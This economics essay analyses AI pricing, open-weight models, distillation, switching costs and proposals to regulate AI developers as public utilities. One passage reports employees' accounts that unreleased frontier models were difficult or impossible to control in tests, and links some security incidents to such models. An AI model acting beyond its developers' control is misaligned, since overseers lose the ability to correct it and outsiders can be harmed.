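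Nvidia also has a reason to want many AI developers instead of a few. Lambert explained in *Interconnects* in November 2026 that large customers can afford to design their own chips, which would reduce Nvidia's profits. Amazon can earn money from Ergo by renting out the computers that run it. But other cloud companies can host an open model too, so Amazon pays for the training and shares the benefit with them.

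Meta's motives are less obvious. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to publish its models because selling access to them wasn't its business. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Its free model can now undercut its own closed one. Patience expects the free model to be good enough for many of the buyers that Muse Wonder needs, and notes that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force. Meta may still gain if outside developers build tools around its models and if its rivals earn less.

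The conditions of the Muse Spark Open license, according to Lambert, include a "Built with Muse" label on products and an acceptable use policy. Companies that deploy the model and have more than $20 million a month in total revenue need a separate agreement with Meta. Other developers of open models use similar terms to claim a share of hosts' revenue, which puts some of the training cost back into the price. For example, a host that pays $1 for computing and owes the developer 20 percent of its revenue has to charge at least $1.25 to break even. Lambert expects many users to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

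Open weights let Chinese developers reach foreign companies that wouldn't send their data to a server in China. They also let hosts with more chips serve those customers. But the developers have earned little from this so far. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. A $1.5 billion frontier training run would take 14 years of that revenue, though Z.ai probably spends much less on a model. Investors have made up the difference. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion in July. At that value, it could raise $1.3 billion by selling another 2 percent of itself.

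How long this can last depends on investors' patience and on companies whose main business is something else. Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* in March 2026 that very few businesses had a real monetary reason to build open models, and that most did so out of hope, principle or generosity. Since then, Amazon has started releasing open models and Meta has resumed, so the supply doesn't seem to be shrinking. Still, a company can stop releasing them at any time. The old weights would remain available, but they would limit the leaders' prices less with each new closed model.

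### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation, or training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the fringe keep up at low cost. A developer collects questions and tasks like those it wants its own model to handle, sends them to the stronger model, and saves the answers, including the steps an agent takes with its tools. It may discard answers that fail a test, such as programs that don't run. Then it trains its own model to produce the remaining answers.

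The data can cost very little. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, or $250,000 at $25 per million tokens. The developer still needs a capable model to start with and computing power for the additional training. The resulting model tends to be weakest on tasks that the examples don't cover. That would fit Interconnects' report that open models in use are less robust than their test scores suggest and need fresh starts more often in long sessions.

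Outsiders rarely know how much a particular model owes to distillation. Axios reported that researchers at Graphistry, a software company, suggested GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This remains unproven, and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. Models can also resemble each other because their developers read the same papers and train on the same web pages, which contain a lot of AI-written text.

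Distillation gives leading AI companies a reason to sell less access to their models, because competitors can use the answers as training data. If selling a model to software developers would earn $500 million in its first three months, but open copies would then cost the company $800 million in later sales, the company gains by delaying developers' access. It can still offer the model inside its own applications, where copying at scale is harder. Nathan Lambert predicted in his newsletter Interconnects in June 2026 that the leading companies would increasingly delay developers' access to their best models, partly for this reason and partly to save computing for more profitable uses.

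### Sending each request to the cheapest adequate model

Routing services let a customer use cheap models for easy requests and expensive ones for hard requests. Some use a small model to estimate how difficult each request is. Others try a cheap model first, check its answer and send the request to an expensive model if the answer fails. Suppose the cheap model costs 10 cents per task, the check costs 5 cents and the leader's model costs $1. If 30 percent of tasks need the leader's model, the average cost is 45 cents per task instead of $1.

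Large companies now sell routing themselves. Google's Gemini agent, launched in October 2026, chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude based on quality and cost, and Microsoft released a small model that directs requests to other models. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model for a customer owns the relationship with that customer. A company that sells both routing and models may also be tempted to choose its own models.

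When customers route easy tasks to cheaper models, the leader loses that business, but its model is still worth as much to them on hard tasks. Suppose a customer has 10 tasks on which the leader's model is worth $4 more than the rival's and 90 on which it is worth 5 cents more. If the customer has to use one model for everything, the leader can charge a premium of up to 44.5 cents per task, or $44.50 in total. If the customer starts routing and the premium stays the same, the leader keeps only the 10 hard tasks and earns a premium of $4.45 in total. It could earn $40 by raising the premium to $4 per task, but only if no other leader offers the same quality for less. Routing therefore hurts leaders most when there are several of them.

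Routing saves less in practice than these examples suggest. Routers misclassify some tasks, and an error that saves a few cents can cost the bank $40. Switching models in the middle of a long job also loses the caching discount.

### Lambert's two tiers

Lambert's June essay describes a market that splits in two. In the upper tier, Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps with Google, form an oligopoly like today's cloud market and earn high margins. He argues that people who depend on coding agents will keep paying for the best because a better agent visibly raises their output, and says he would pay $2,000 a month for his own tools. The leaders can also design the model, the software around it and the hardware to work together, which is harder for an open model that has to run everywhere.

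The lower tier runs on open models at commodity prices. A company adapts a model that does a particular job well enough, then keeps it because replacing it is expensive. Several firms supply each part of the service, so none can charge much. Lambert expects this tier to create more total value than Anthropic and OpenAI, spread over many more companies. He thinks the split will take 5 to 10 years to become clear, because the computing shortage and investors' subsidies distort prices for now.

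This is close to what the bank and the shop would produce, and CAISI's price comparison suggests that the lower tier already exists. It is less clear how much work belongs in the upper tier. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that outside coding, a better model usually adds little. In their example of a tax authority looking for fraud, existing models can do much of the analysis, but officials still have to justify every decision legally and defend it on appeal. They conclude that most organizations would gain more from reorganizing their work than from replacing a six-month-old model. If they are right, the upper tier will be profitable but small. Corporate spending in 2026 suggests a larger upper tier, though much of it went to coding, the one area where both sides agree that a better model is worth paying more for.

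Similar predictions go back to 2023, when SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. Volunteers were then quickly and cheaply improving LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked. The researcher argued that these volunteers would overtake Google and OpenAI, and that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable.

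The memo was right that secrets would spread and that open models would stay close, but wrong about who would build them. The leading open models of 2026 come from well-funded companies, and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, far too many for most hobbyists to train. The memo's prediction about customers has also failed so far, as Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue shows. Free models have become comparable to paid ones for a lot of ordinary work, but not for the work on which customers spend most.

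### A shared model as insurance

Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that Europe and other middle powers jointly pay for an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. They could fall back on it if the leaders rationed access or if one provider dominated the market. Garicano and Saa-Requejo consider this affordable because the model would not have to compete for first place. China's private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion, compared with $286 billion in the United States, yet Chinese open models have stayed within months of the leaders.

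One reader, who had helped write an earlier proposal for a public European AI laboratory, doubted that a strategy based on open models would work. He pointed to CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 was much further behind than it seemed, and thought Europe should build more computing capacity instead. Another reader asked why governments should enter a business that, according to the essay, is likely to be unprofitable, when European companies could benefit from the low prices.

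The second objection is weaker than it looks, because insurance can be worth buying even if it loses money in most years. Suppose the member countries spend $100 billion a year on AI and the shared model costs them $5 billion. A one-in-five chance of preventing a 25 percent price increase would be enough to cover that cost. But the shared model adds little while Meta, Amazon and several Chinese companies publish models of similar quality for free. Its value depends on how likely those companies are to stop, and on whether Europe could then build a good replacement, which might take years.

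The first objection is harder to answer. An open-weight model can limit prices only for work it does well, so a model eight months behind would do little for the bank. Even for simpler work, somebody has to run the model. If the leaders raised their prices during a chip shortage, countries without their own data centers would have the weights but couldn't serve the customers who wanted to switch.

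## Can AI companies avoid price competition by selling more than a model?

A cheaper model can hold down prices only for customers who can switch to it, so AI companies have a reason to sell something harder to replace than a model. Narayanan and Kapur expect the price of tokens to fall toward marginal cost, but they think developers will probably escape the consequences by moving "up the stack" to finished products such as ChatGPT, then to software built around a customer's own records, and eventually to agents that work like staff.

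AI companies hope to follow the example of business software, which has kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. Business software costs almost nothing to copy, stays useful for years and is hard to replace. AI companies can't match the first two properties, because every request uses computing power and models become outdated within months, so their plan depends mostly on being hard to replace. Earlier attempts by other companies to move beyond selling a commodity had mixed results. IBM became a services company as computers turned into a commodity, and eventually sold its PC division to Lenovo. Telephone companies tried just as hard to sell more than connections, but failed.

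### How switching costs raise prices

A customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment that works with only one seller and that it would have to repeat to use another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) summarizes the standard theory, in which sellers can't commit to future prices and customers buy more than once.

Suppose companies A and B each spend $100 a year to serve a customer, and changing companies costs the customer $40. If A wins the customer in the first year, it can charge just under $140 in the second, because B can't go below $100 without losing money. Both companies foresee this, so they compete for the customer in the first year until the price falls to $60, where the first year's loss equals the second year's gain.

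| | Year 1 price | Year 2 price | Seller's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| $40 switching cost | $60 | $140 | $0 |
| $40 switching cost, weak competition for new customers | $90 | $140 | $30 |
| $10 switching cost | $90 | $110 | $0 |

In the second row, the customer pays $200 over two years, the same as without switching costs. A earns a 29 percent margin in the second year but makes no profit overall. A high margin on existing customers is therefore poor evidence of lasting profits unless we know what the company spent to win them. Free versions of chatbots, and subscriptions priced below the cost of serving heavy users, may be the AI industry's equivalent of the $60 price.

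The third row is more likely when computing is scarce, since a company that can't serve more customers has no reason to pay to attract them. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys many richer economic models and concludes that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Klemperer adds that there is little convincing real-world evidence.

Switching costs can even help a company that has no customers yet. Suppose company A has 900 locked-in customers, company B has none, and 100 new customers arrive. Serving each customer costs $100, nobody will pay more than $140, and each company must charge everyone the same price. A earns $36,000 by charging its old customers $140. If B offers $135, A would have to charge less than that to win the newcomers, and would earn less than $35,000 from all 1,000 customers. So A leaves the newcomers to B, which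 makes $35 on each. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. It makes entry easier in a growing market, but buyers still pay far more than cost.

### Memory and company data

An assistant that has worked with someone for a year has learned their projects and preferences. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) calls this within-user learning and argues that it makes switching costs grow with use. Suppose the assistant's knowledge adds $1 of monthly value for every month of use, up to $12 a month. A replacement that starts from nothing and learns at the same speed is worth $12 less in its first month, $11 less in its second and so on, so switching costs the user $78 in total. But even an imperfect transfer of knowledge can remove most of this cost. If the user can carry over two thirds of what the old assistant knew, the loss falls to $10.

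Individuals can already make such transfers. In March, Google introduced a tool for bringing memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini (*Make the switch*, 2026). With Anthropic's tool for Claude, the user pastes in a prompt that asks the old assistant to write out what it remembers, then pastes the answer into Claude. This takes less than a minute, according to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*. It moves memories but not past chats, as MemoryPlugin's *How to Sync Memory Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, and More* points out while promoting its own product for syncing them. OpenAI could hardly block the method without stopping ChatGPT from telling users what it knows about them.

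Chatbot memory did not keep people from trying a competitor in early 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT* reports that a "QuitChatGPT" movement led many users to change chatbots, and that Claude reached the top of Apple's app store. But downloads don't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT.

Business customers build searchable collections of documents, custom instructions, tests and specially adapted models, which they can't move to another AI provider by pasting in a summary. But much of the underlying data sits in systems run by Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where AI developers can't easily reach it. Those software companies may therefore have a stronger hold on the customer than the AI company does.

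### Agents that know how the work gets done

AI companies could avoid price competition by supplying the agents that connect a customer's systems. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first release from a major AI company designed to act as a digital worker. An agent shared by several teams learns who approves what, which exceptions are normal and how departments hand work to each other, much of which nobody has written down. They warn that without built-in portability, the agent could become effectively impossible for the company to replace. Staff may also lose practice at doing the work unaided, or become skilled mainly in one company's tools.

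Rapid progress can strengthen this lock-in. Suppose a bank would have to spend $600,000 on new instructions, tests and training to replace its agents, and a rival's better model would save it $100,000 a month. The bank should switch if the rival stays ahead for a year, but not if the lead lasts four months, because it would then save only $400,000. When AI companies keep overtaking one another, no lead may last long enough to pay for a switch, although a permanently lower price still could.

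There is little evidence yet that agents bind customers this tightly. In a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, summarized by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, most respondents used several AI providers, often including ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude or Gemini. A company with two providers can easily move new work between them, but it can still be stuck with each for existing work, for example if its programmers depend on Claude and its office staff on Copilot. The survey also predates Claude Tag by a year.

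AI companies may find it harder to lock in customers in regulated industries. Hospitals, banks and law firms have strong reasons to limit an outside agent's access to their information, and an agent with less access is easier to replace. A reader of Narayanan and Kapur's essay went further, arguing that privacy law effectively forces American hospitals to run AI on their own premises, but the law lets hospitals use cloud services under suitable contracts.

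### Contracts and bundles

A contract can create a switching cost even if the technology doesn't. Suppose a company commits to spending $10 million a year with one developer and has used only $6 million. It owes the remaining $4 million whether or not it uses the tokens, so buying them from a competitor at any price would add to its spending. Multi-year agreements and prepaid credits have a similar effect.

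These contracts don't yet cover much of Anthropic's business. Its guaranteed future revenue of $13.8 billion equals about two months of sales at October's rate. Large buyers also have specialists who negotiate such terms, and antitrust authorities can examine contracts more easily than customers' habits.

Bundling threatens OpenAI and Anthropic more than it helps them. Microsoft includes Copilot in its office software, and Google includes Gemini in Workspace. Suppose an employer values Claude at $30 a month per worker and Copilot at $18. If Copilot comes with a subscription that the employer needs anyway, Anthropic can charge at most $12 for Claude. If Claude costs $15 to run, Anthropic loses the sale despite having the better product. Microsoft can recover Copilot's cost through the subscription price, but the employer can't save that money by choosing Claude.

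In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj attribute advantages of this kind to complementary assets, the infrastructure and capabilities a company needs to profit from an invention. Microsoft and Google already have the sales staff, the contracts and the software people work in. Security concerns may also help them. The OECD warns that as agents gain more access to companies' systems, worries about cyberattacks could raise switching costs and push customers toward bundles of AI and security software.

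Bundling hasn't yet kept companies from paying for separate AI products. Anthropic and OpenAI took 86 percent of corporate AI spending in late 2026, though that share may exaggerate their position because AI included in an office subscription doesn't necessarily count as AI spending. Phones could be a harder market for them. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) argues that lock-in and the exclusion of rivals are most likely in products built on models, especially where a phone's operating system has a model built in. A white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research center, argues against treating every such integration as a repeat of earlier Big Tech cases, because AI may disrupt the established companies too. Both positions are compatible with the corporate data, in which large software companies, despite obvious advantages, lost most of the spending to two younger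 firms.

### Learning from customers

A developer could gain broader protection from competitors if each customer's use improved the product for everyone else. Data from new customers would make the product better, which would attract still more customers. Hagiu calls this across-user learning. It can produce a lasting leader, as it arguably did in web search, where each click shows which result a user preferred.

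Language models get weaker signals from their users. If a user stops after receiving a legal summary, the summary may have been excellent or useless. Business customers also don't want their data to help their competitors, so developers sell versions that keep each customer's data separate. These versions can still learn from each customer's own use, but they lose much of the benefit of learning across customers. Rival developers can also buy data, use public collections or start from an open-weight model.

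In *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?*, Hagiu and Wright (2025) concluded that ChatGPT probably can't rely on data to dominate its market. They saw more potential in cross-side network effects, in which users attract outside developers, whose applications attract more users. A year later, Narayanan and Kapur called the GPT Store unsuccessful and thought Claude had too few plugins to keep customers from leaving.

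They think learning across customers could still become widespread if one company in each industry agreed to share its data. For example, a hospital chain might share its data in return for a large discount, and the developer could then sell a better medical model to other hospitals. But a competing developer could make the same offer to another chain, so the advantage would last only if the first chain's data were unusually good or its deal were exclusive.

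### Reputation and attachment

A company may never learn whether a strategy memo gave good advice. Economists use the term credence goods for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Buyers of legal advice or consulting tend to rely on reputation, and a cheaper seller has trouble proving that it is just as good. The same caution among buyers could help AI companies avoid price competition in work that requires judgment. The effect should be weakest in coding and customer support, where customers can measure results, and coding accounts for much of the spending on AI.

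Some people also become attached to a particular model's personality. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o until the company brought it back. Such attachment can be strong, but these users preferred an old model to OpenAI's own newer one. A developer that wants to profit from attachment has to keep running old models or make new ones feel the same, and either choice limits how it can improve its models. Businesses that use AI to process invoices presumably care much less about its personality.

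### Charging for finished work

Companies spend far more on labor than on software, so a developer that sells AI agents that do employees' work can compete for a much larger budget. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". A developer might charge for each customer complaint its agent resolves, or take a share of the money the agent saves.

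Charging for outcomes doesn't remove competition. Suppose an AI agent uses 30 cents of computing on each complaint and resolves 60 out of 100, so each resolved complaint costs the seller 50 cents. If a human employee costs $6 per complaint, a seller without rivals could charge nearly $6. Two sellers with equally good agents would undercut each other until the price reached 50 cents. Narayanan and Kapur therefore treat outcome pricing as a way to collect more from customers who already find it hard to leave.

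Measuring the outcome is difficult too. Suppose the seller charges $1 per closed complaint, and its agent closes 80 but fixes only 60. The customer pays $20 for complaints that weren't fixed, and the seller has an incentive to close more without solving them. The customer can also cheat, by putting three problems into one complaint. A contract could let the customer withhold the fee if the same person writes again within a week, but some dissatisfied people never write again.

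A seller that charges a share of the customer's savings must estimate what costs would have been without the AI. Suppose a customer's annual support costs fall from $1 million to $700,000, and the seller asks for 20 percent of the savings, or $60,000. The customer replies that $200,000 of the savings came from fixing a defect in its product, so it owes only $20,000. Settling the dispute requires detailed knowledge of the customer's business, which AI developers mostly lack and established software companies have spent decades acquiring.

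OpenAI met a milder version of this distrust when customers rejected its plan to charge a single price per task. Outcome pricing will probably spread first in narrow jobs where both sides can count the results. Because sellers pay for failed attempts under this model, they may refuse customers whose problems are unusually hard.

### Making it easier to leave

Narayanan and Kapur want governments to require portability and set common technical standards before customers become locked in. They think authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have focused too much on the lower layers of the industry. The OECD also recommends interoperability, meaning that products from different companies work together. It notes that acting too early can discourage innovation, while acting too late may let a few companies entrench themselves.

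The European Union has the most developed rules. Its Data Act, most of which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives cloud customers the right to move their data to another provider. As adopted, it limits the notice customers must give to two months and normally gives the old provider 30 days to complete the move. It also bans switching fees from January 12, 2027. Its definition of a cloud service is broad enough to cover many hosted AI products, but lawmakers had ordinary cloud computing in mind.

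That leaves several gaps for AI. The act doesn't count penalties for ending a contract early as switching fees, so a spending commitment can still keep a customer from leaving. Providers may also withhold their trade secrets. A company can clearly take its own documents, but it is less clear who owns what an agent has learned from them. Hagiu asked in 2024 whether portability would require a provider to hand over its own data along with the user's. Even with a complete export, a customer would still have to retrain staff and check that the new agent handles the old exceptions correctly.

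Open standards reduce a different part of the cost of switching models. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, gives models a common way to connect to databases and other tools. A company that has built such a connection for Claude can reuse it with another model. Narayanan and Kapur expect customers and independent integrators to retain more of the value if standards like this keep the software that coordinates agents simple and replaceable. But the OECD cautions that common standards can favor the first companies to build around them.

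Making it easier to switch providers doesn't always make AI cheaper overall. In the two-year example, cutting the switching cost from $40 to $10 lowers the second-year price from $140 to $110 but raises the first-year price from $60 to $90, so the customer still pays $200 in total. Hagiu notes that forcing companies to share data can also hurt consumers, because a company that expects to lose its advantage competes less hard to gain it. Easier switching therefore helps most when companies aren't discounting much to win new customers, such as during a computing shortage. It also helps customers who didn't foresee the later price.

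### Keeping the best model off the market

A developer can decline to sell its best model instead of locking customers in. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Employees were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

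Neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Recent events support Anthropic's point. Mills traces some of the industry's most serious security incidents, including the hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to unreleased models. Unreleased models have also produced valuable work. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

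The employees in Mills's report were worried about safety, but developers also have commercial reasons to hold models back. A developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and competitors can't copy answers they never see. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is building AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails.

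A developer can profit from an unreleased model most easily in fields such as AI research, where it already has everything else it needs. In other fields it needs partners. Suppose the model could find a drug worth $500 million to a pharmaceutical company. Selling the necessary tokens might bring in $2 million, while a 10 percent share of the drug would be worth $50 million. The developer can't run clinical trials, so it might offer the model to one drug company in exchange for that share and refuse the others. The best AI would then be available only to chosen partners, unlike a utility, which has to serve everyone, or a product on open sale. The OECD warns that such selective access could favor large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance.

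The main obstacle to keeping all new models internal is money. Open-weight models would match the ones already on sale within months, pushing down their prices. Anthropic currently sells access to its models to pay for the computing it has committed to. If only one of the two companies held back its new models, the other could take its customers. A gradual version is easier to finance, in which the newest model goes first to the developer's own researchers, then to selected partners, and to the public only after a stronger model has replaced it.

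## How would public utility regulation of AI work?

Public utilities have a duty to serve. If the same duty applied to an AI developer, it couldn't reserve its newest model for chosen partners. Altman didn't mention this duty when he compared AI to electricity, but some American legal scholars want to impose it on parts of the AI industry.

### Which layers resemble a utility?

Sitaraman lists features that utilities tend to share. Customers mostly use what utilities sell as an input to something else, as a factory uses electricity. Utilities sell services, which customers can't trade among themselves as they can goods. Competition is also weakened by factors such as high fixed costs, network effects, switching costs or a need for companies in the same layer to connect to one another.

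*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and finds the first two highly concentrated. The table applies Sitaraman's features to the market in late 2026.

| Layer | Input to other work? | Service? | What weakens competition | Resemblance to a utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
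| Chips | Yes | Making them is, the chips aren't | Nvidia's and TSMC's dominance | Partial |
| Cloud | Yes | Yes | Three large companies, costly switching | Strong |
| Models | Yes | Yes, unless the weights are public | Training costs | Fairly strong at the frontier, weak below it |
| Applications | Sometimes | Yes | Customers' habits and stored work | Mostly weak |

Narechania and Sitaraman would treat cloud companies as utilities that sell computing capacity for any use. A stricter test comes from McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*. He would regulate an asset as a natural monopoly only if it meets five conditions:

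- It keeps getting cheaper per unit, or more useful, as it grows.
- Competing versions of it would be much alike.
- Its owner can separate it from the rest of the business.
- It has looked like a natural monopoly for a long time.
- Regulating it serves an important social purpose. Lower prices alone will almost never be enough.

McNish thinks Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are different enough for competition to work, so even the table's strongest case for utility regulation is disputed. The case for regulating frontier models is weaker under his test. Their cost per request falls as usage grows, but many customers pay twice as much for Anthropic's models as for OpenAI's, and OpenAI lost almost half its market share in three years. The case could become stronger if most developers dropped out and one stayed ahead for a decade.

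McNish would also regulate the narrowest possible asset. He might make a utility of Google's index of web pages, but not of the search engine that uses it. Google's index covers about 45 billion pages. Microsoft reportedly spent $4.5 billion to index 7 billion, and there is little value in having several such indexes. The AI equivalent might be a shared collection of training data, with competing models trained on it.

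### Equal access and the AI Neutrality proposal

Utility law usually requires companies to charge similar customers similar prices. Otherwise, a company could avoid its duty to serve everyone by charging some customers more than they can pay. Railroads and telephone companies had to publish their prices, called tariffs, and couldn't charge anything else. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider such rules for cloud computing and AI models, and for chips while they are scarce.

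*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) drafts a law of this kind for model developers. Its main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant relied on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Within a month, Anthropic told Windsurf, with less than five days' notice, that it would cut off the startup's direct access to several Claude models. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf later fell through.

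The draft law would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability and access to model versions. Developers could still sell faster or better service at a higher price. They couldn't favor companies they own or have invested in, charge customers for switching, or use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with that customer. They would have to publish their prices and their reasons for denying service. They could refuse to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries and customers under sanctions, and could act against fraud and security threats.

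Much would depend on what "similarly situated" means. Ramzanali and Rajan think the rule would have protected Windsurf. Anthropic could reply that a company about to join OpenAI isn't like other customers, because OpenAI could train its own models on Claude's answers. The draft has no exception for this practice, known as distillation. Adding one would give developers an excuse to cut off almost any competitor, but without one they might have to help rivals copy their models.

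A developer's own products raise a harder problem. Suppose a coding task uses $3 of computing, and the developer charges startups $8 for the tokens. The developer's own coding tool has $1 of other costs and sells for $7 per task, a profit of $3. A startup with the same $1 of other costs must charge at least $9 to break even. A neutrality rule could make the developer charge its own tool $8 too, but that only moves money from one division to another. To help the startup, a regulator would have to stop the developer from selling at $7 or decide that $8 is too much for the tokens.

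Another weakness, according to McNish, is that a nondiscrimination rule applies only to companies that already serve outsiders, so it can punish those that tried being open. A developer that keeps its best model to itself has no customers for it to discriminate between. The rule could therefore give developers one more reason not to sell their best models.

Ramzanali and Rajan argue that regulation can still be needed while the lead keeps changing hands. They say a series of short monopolies can be worse than one long one for companies that build on the models, because early leads may turn into lasting ones. OpenAI's loss of market share is so far evidence against early leads lasting. The argument is stronger for a startup that depends on one model, since it can lose customers in five days without access, even if a better model comes out the next month.

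### Splitting companies up

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separating lines of business to requiring neutrality, because regulators can see what a company owns more easily than whether it treats everyone fairly. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so they had no reason to favor their own coal over a competitor's. Equal access rules would still be needed after separation, because an independent cloud company could still refuse customers or overcharge them.

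Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, has proposed separating AI infrastructure from AI systems. She confirmed on December 1 that Amazon would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). Google would face a similar choice. Anthropic, which rents most of its computing power, could continue largely as before, but Amazon and Google might have to sell their stakes in it.

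American telephone history offers some support for separation. The Bell System once ran about 85 percent of local and long-distance service and also made most of the equipment. The government broke it up in the 1980s. Lawrence reports in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that the local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Bell's manufacturer in 1982 but only 58 percent in 1986. After the breakup, telecom patents became more numerous and more varied, and Bell's laboratory produced as many high-quality patents as before.

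Electricity is a less encouraging example. McNish argues that opening up the grid caused repeated coordination crises without noticeably improving cost or service. Separation seems to work best when the parts need little coordination. A telephone only has to fit the jack, but AI companies gain a lot by designing chips, data centers and models together.

Regulators can also require companies to make their products work together, without breaking the companies up. In 1968 regulators began to let customers attach other companies' devices to Bell's lines, and the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Lawrence suggests that standard connections could similarly increase the number of companies making AI applications, even if only a few make the models.

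McNish cautions that access rules are simple only when sharing costs almost nothing. Telephone companies can follow common rules for passing calls along at almost no expense, but a data center costs money to run, so someone has to decide what outsiders pay. In 2025 a court ordered Google to share some search data with competitors at marginal cost. Google has an incentive to overstate that cost, and its competitors to understate it. McNish concludes that most access rules that work will resemble traditional utility regulation, with a commission setting the price.

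### The regulatory bargain

Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* describes utilities as "essentially legal monopolies that operate under government oversight". Traditionally, the state keeps competitors out of a utility's territory. In return, the utility serves everyone there at prices the state controls, which give investors a fair chance to earn a reasonable return.

The duty to serve everyone is one reason to keep competitors out. Suppose a power company has 100 city customers who cost $50 each to serve and 100 rural customers who cost $150, and it must charge everyone $100. A competitor that serves only the city could charge $60 and take all the city customers. The power company would then have to charge the rural ones $150. AI companies hardly have this problem, because a request from a rural area costs about as much to answer as one from a city.

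AI developers might like the bargain for a different reason. A protected developer could charge enough to cover the cost of training, which it couldn't do in a price war. Sitaraman lists preventing "destructive competition" among the traditional goals of utility law. But customers would lose the low prices and depend on one company's judgment about what to build next.

Jayapal's plan includes the licensing half of the bargain. She would have AI companies obtain federal charters, as banks do, and would put union and public-interest representatives on their boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter system needn't limit competition much if it admits every company that meets its standards, but it would create a protected oligopoly if it admitted only a few and didn't regulate their prices.

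### From costs to a price

A commission that sets prices in the traditional way first works out how much revenue the company needs:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and rent. Depreciation pays investors back for equipment over its useful life. The rate base is the capital that investors have put in and not yet got back. The allowed return on the rate base is the company's profit, out of which it also pays interest on its debt.

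Suppose a power company has $600 million of operating costs, $100 million of depreciation, $50 million of taxes and a rate base of $2 billion. At an allowed return of 8 percent, it may collect $910 million. If it expects to sell 9.1 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents.

Under this formula, Anthropic would earn almost no profit, because it rents most of its computing. Rent is an operating cost, so the prices customers pay would cover it but include no profit on it. The table shows what Anthropic's yearly profit would be under different definitions of capital that a commission might use, assuming an allowed return of 10 percent.

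| What the commission counts | Rate base | Allowed profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Property and equipment bought in the first half of 2026 | $0.48bn | $48m |
| Training, if it cost $12bn a year and models lasted one year | $6bn | $600m |
| Signed leases for future capacity, at their full value | $321bn | $32bn |

For comparison, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter. Counting training as capital wouldn't raise the allowed profit much, because a model loses value so quickly that little of its cost is left to depreciate at any time. Counting leases would be far too generous, because the data centers' owners already include a profit in the rent, so customers would pay for a return on the same buildings twice. If a commission did count leases, it would include only the present value of future rent, which is well below $321 billion.

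A commission also could not base prices on Anthropic's stock market value, because that value depends on expected profits, which would depend on the prices the commission allowed. If high prices made the shares more valuable, the higher value would seem to justify the high prices.

American regulators faced a similar problem with trucking companies, which had high revenue but little capital. They looked at operating costs as a share of revenue instead. If the target is 93 percent, a company with $93 of costs may collect $100. This would give an AI developer a reasonable profit, but every additional $93 it spent on computing would add $7 of profit, so it would have little reason to cut costs.

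### Why a regulated developer would buy its chips

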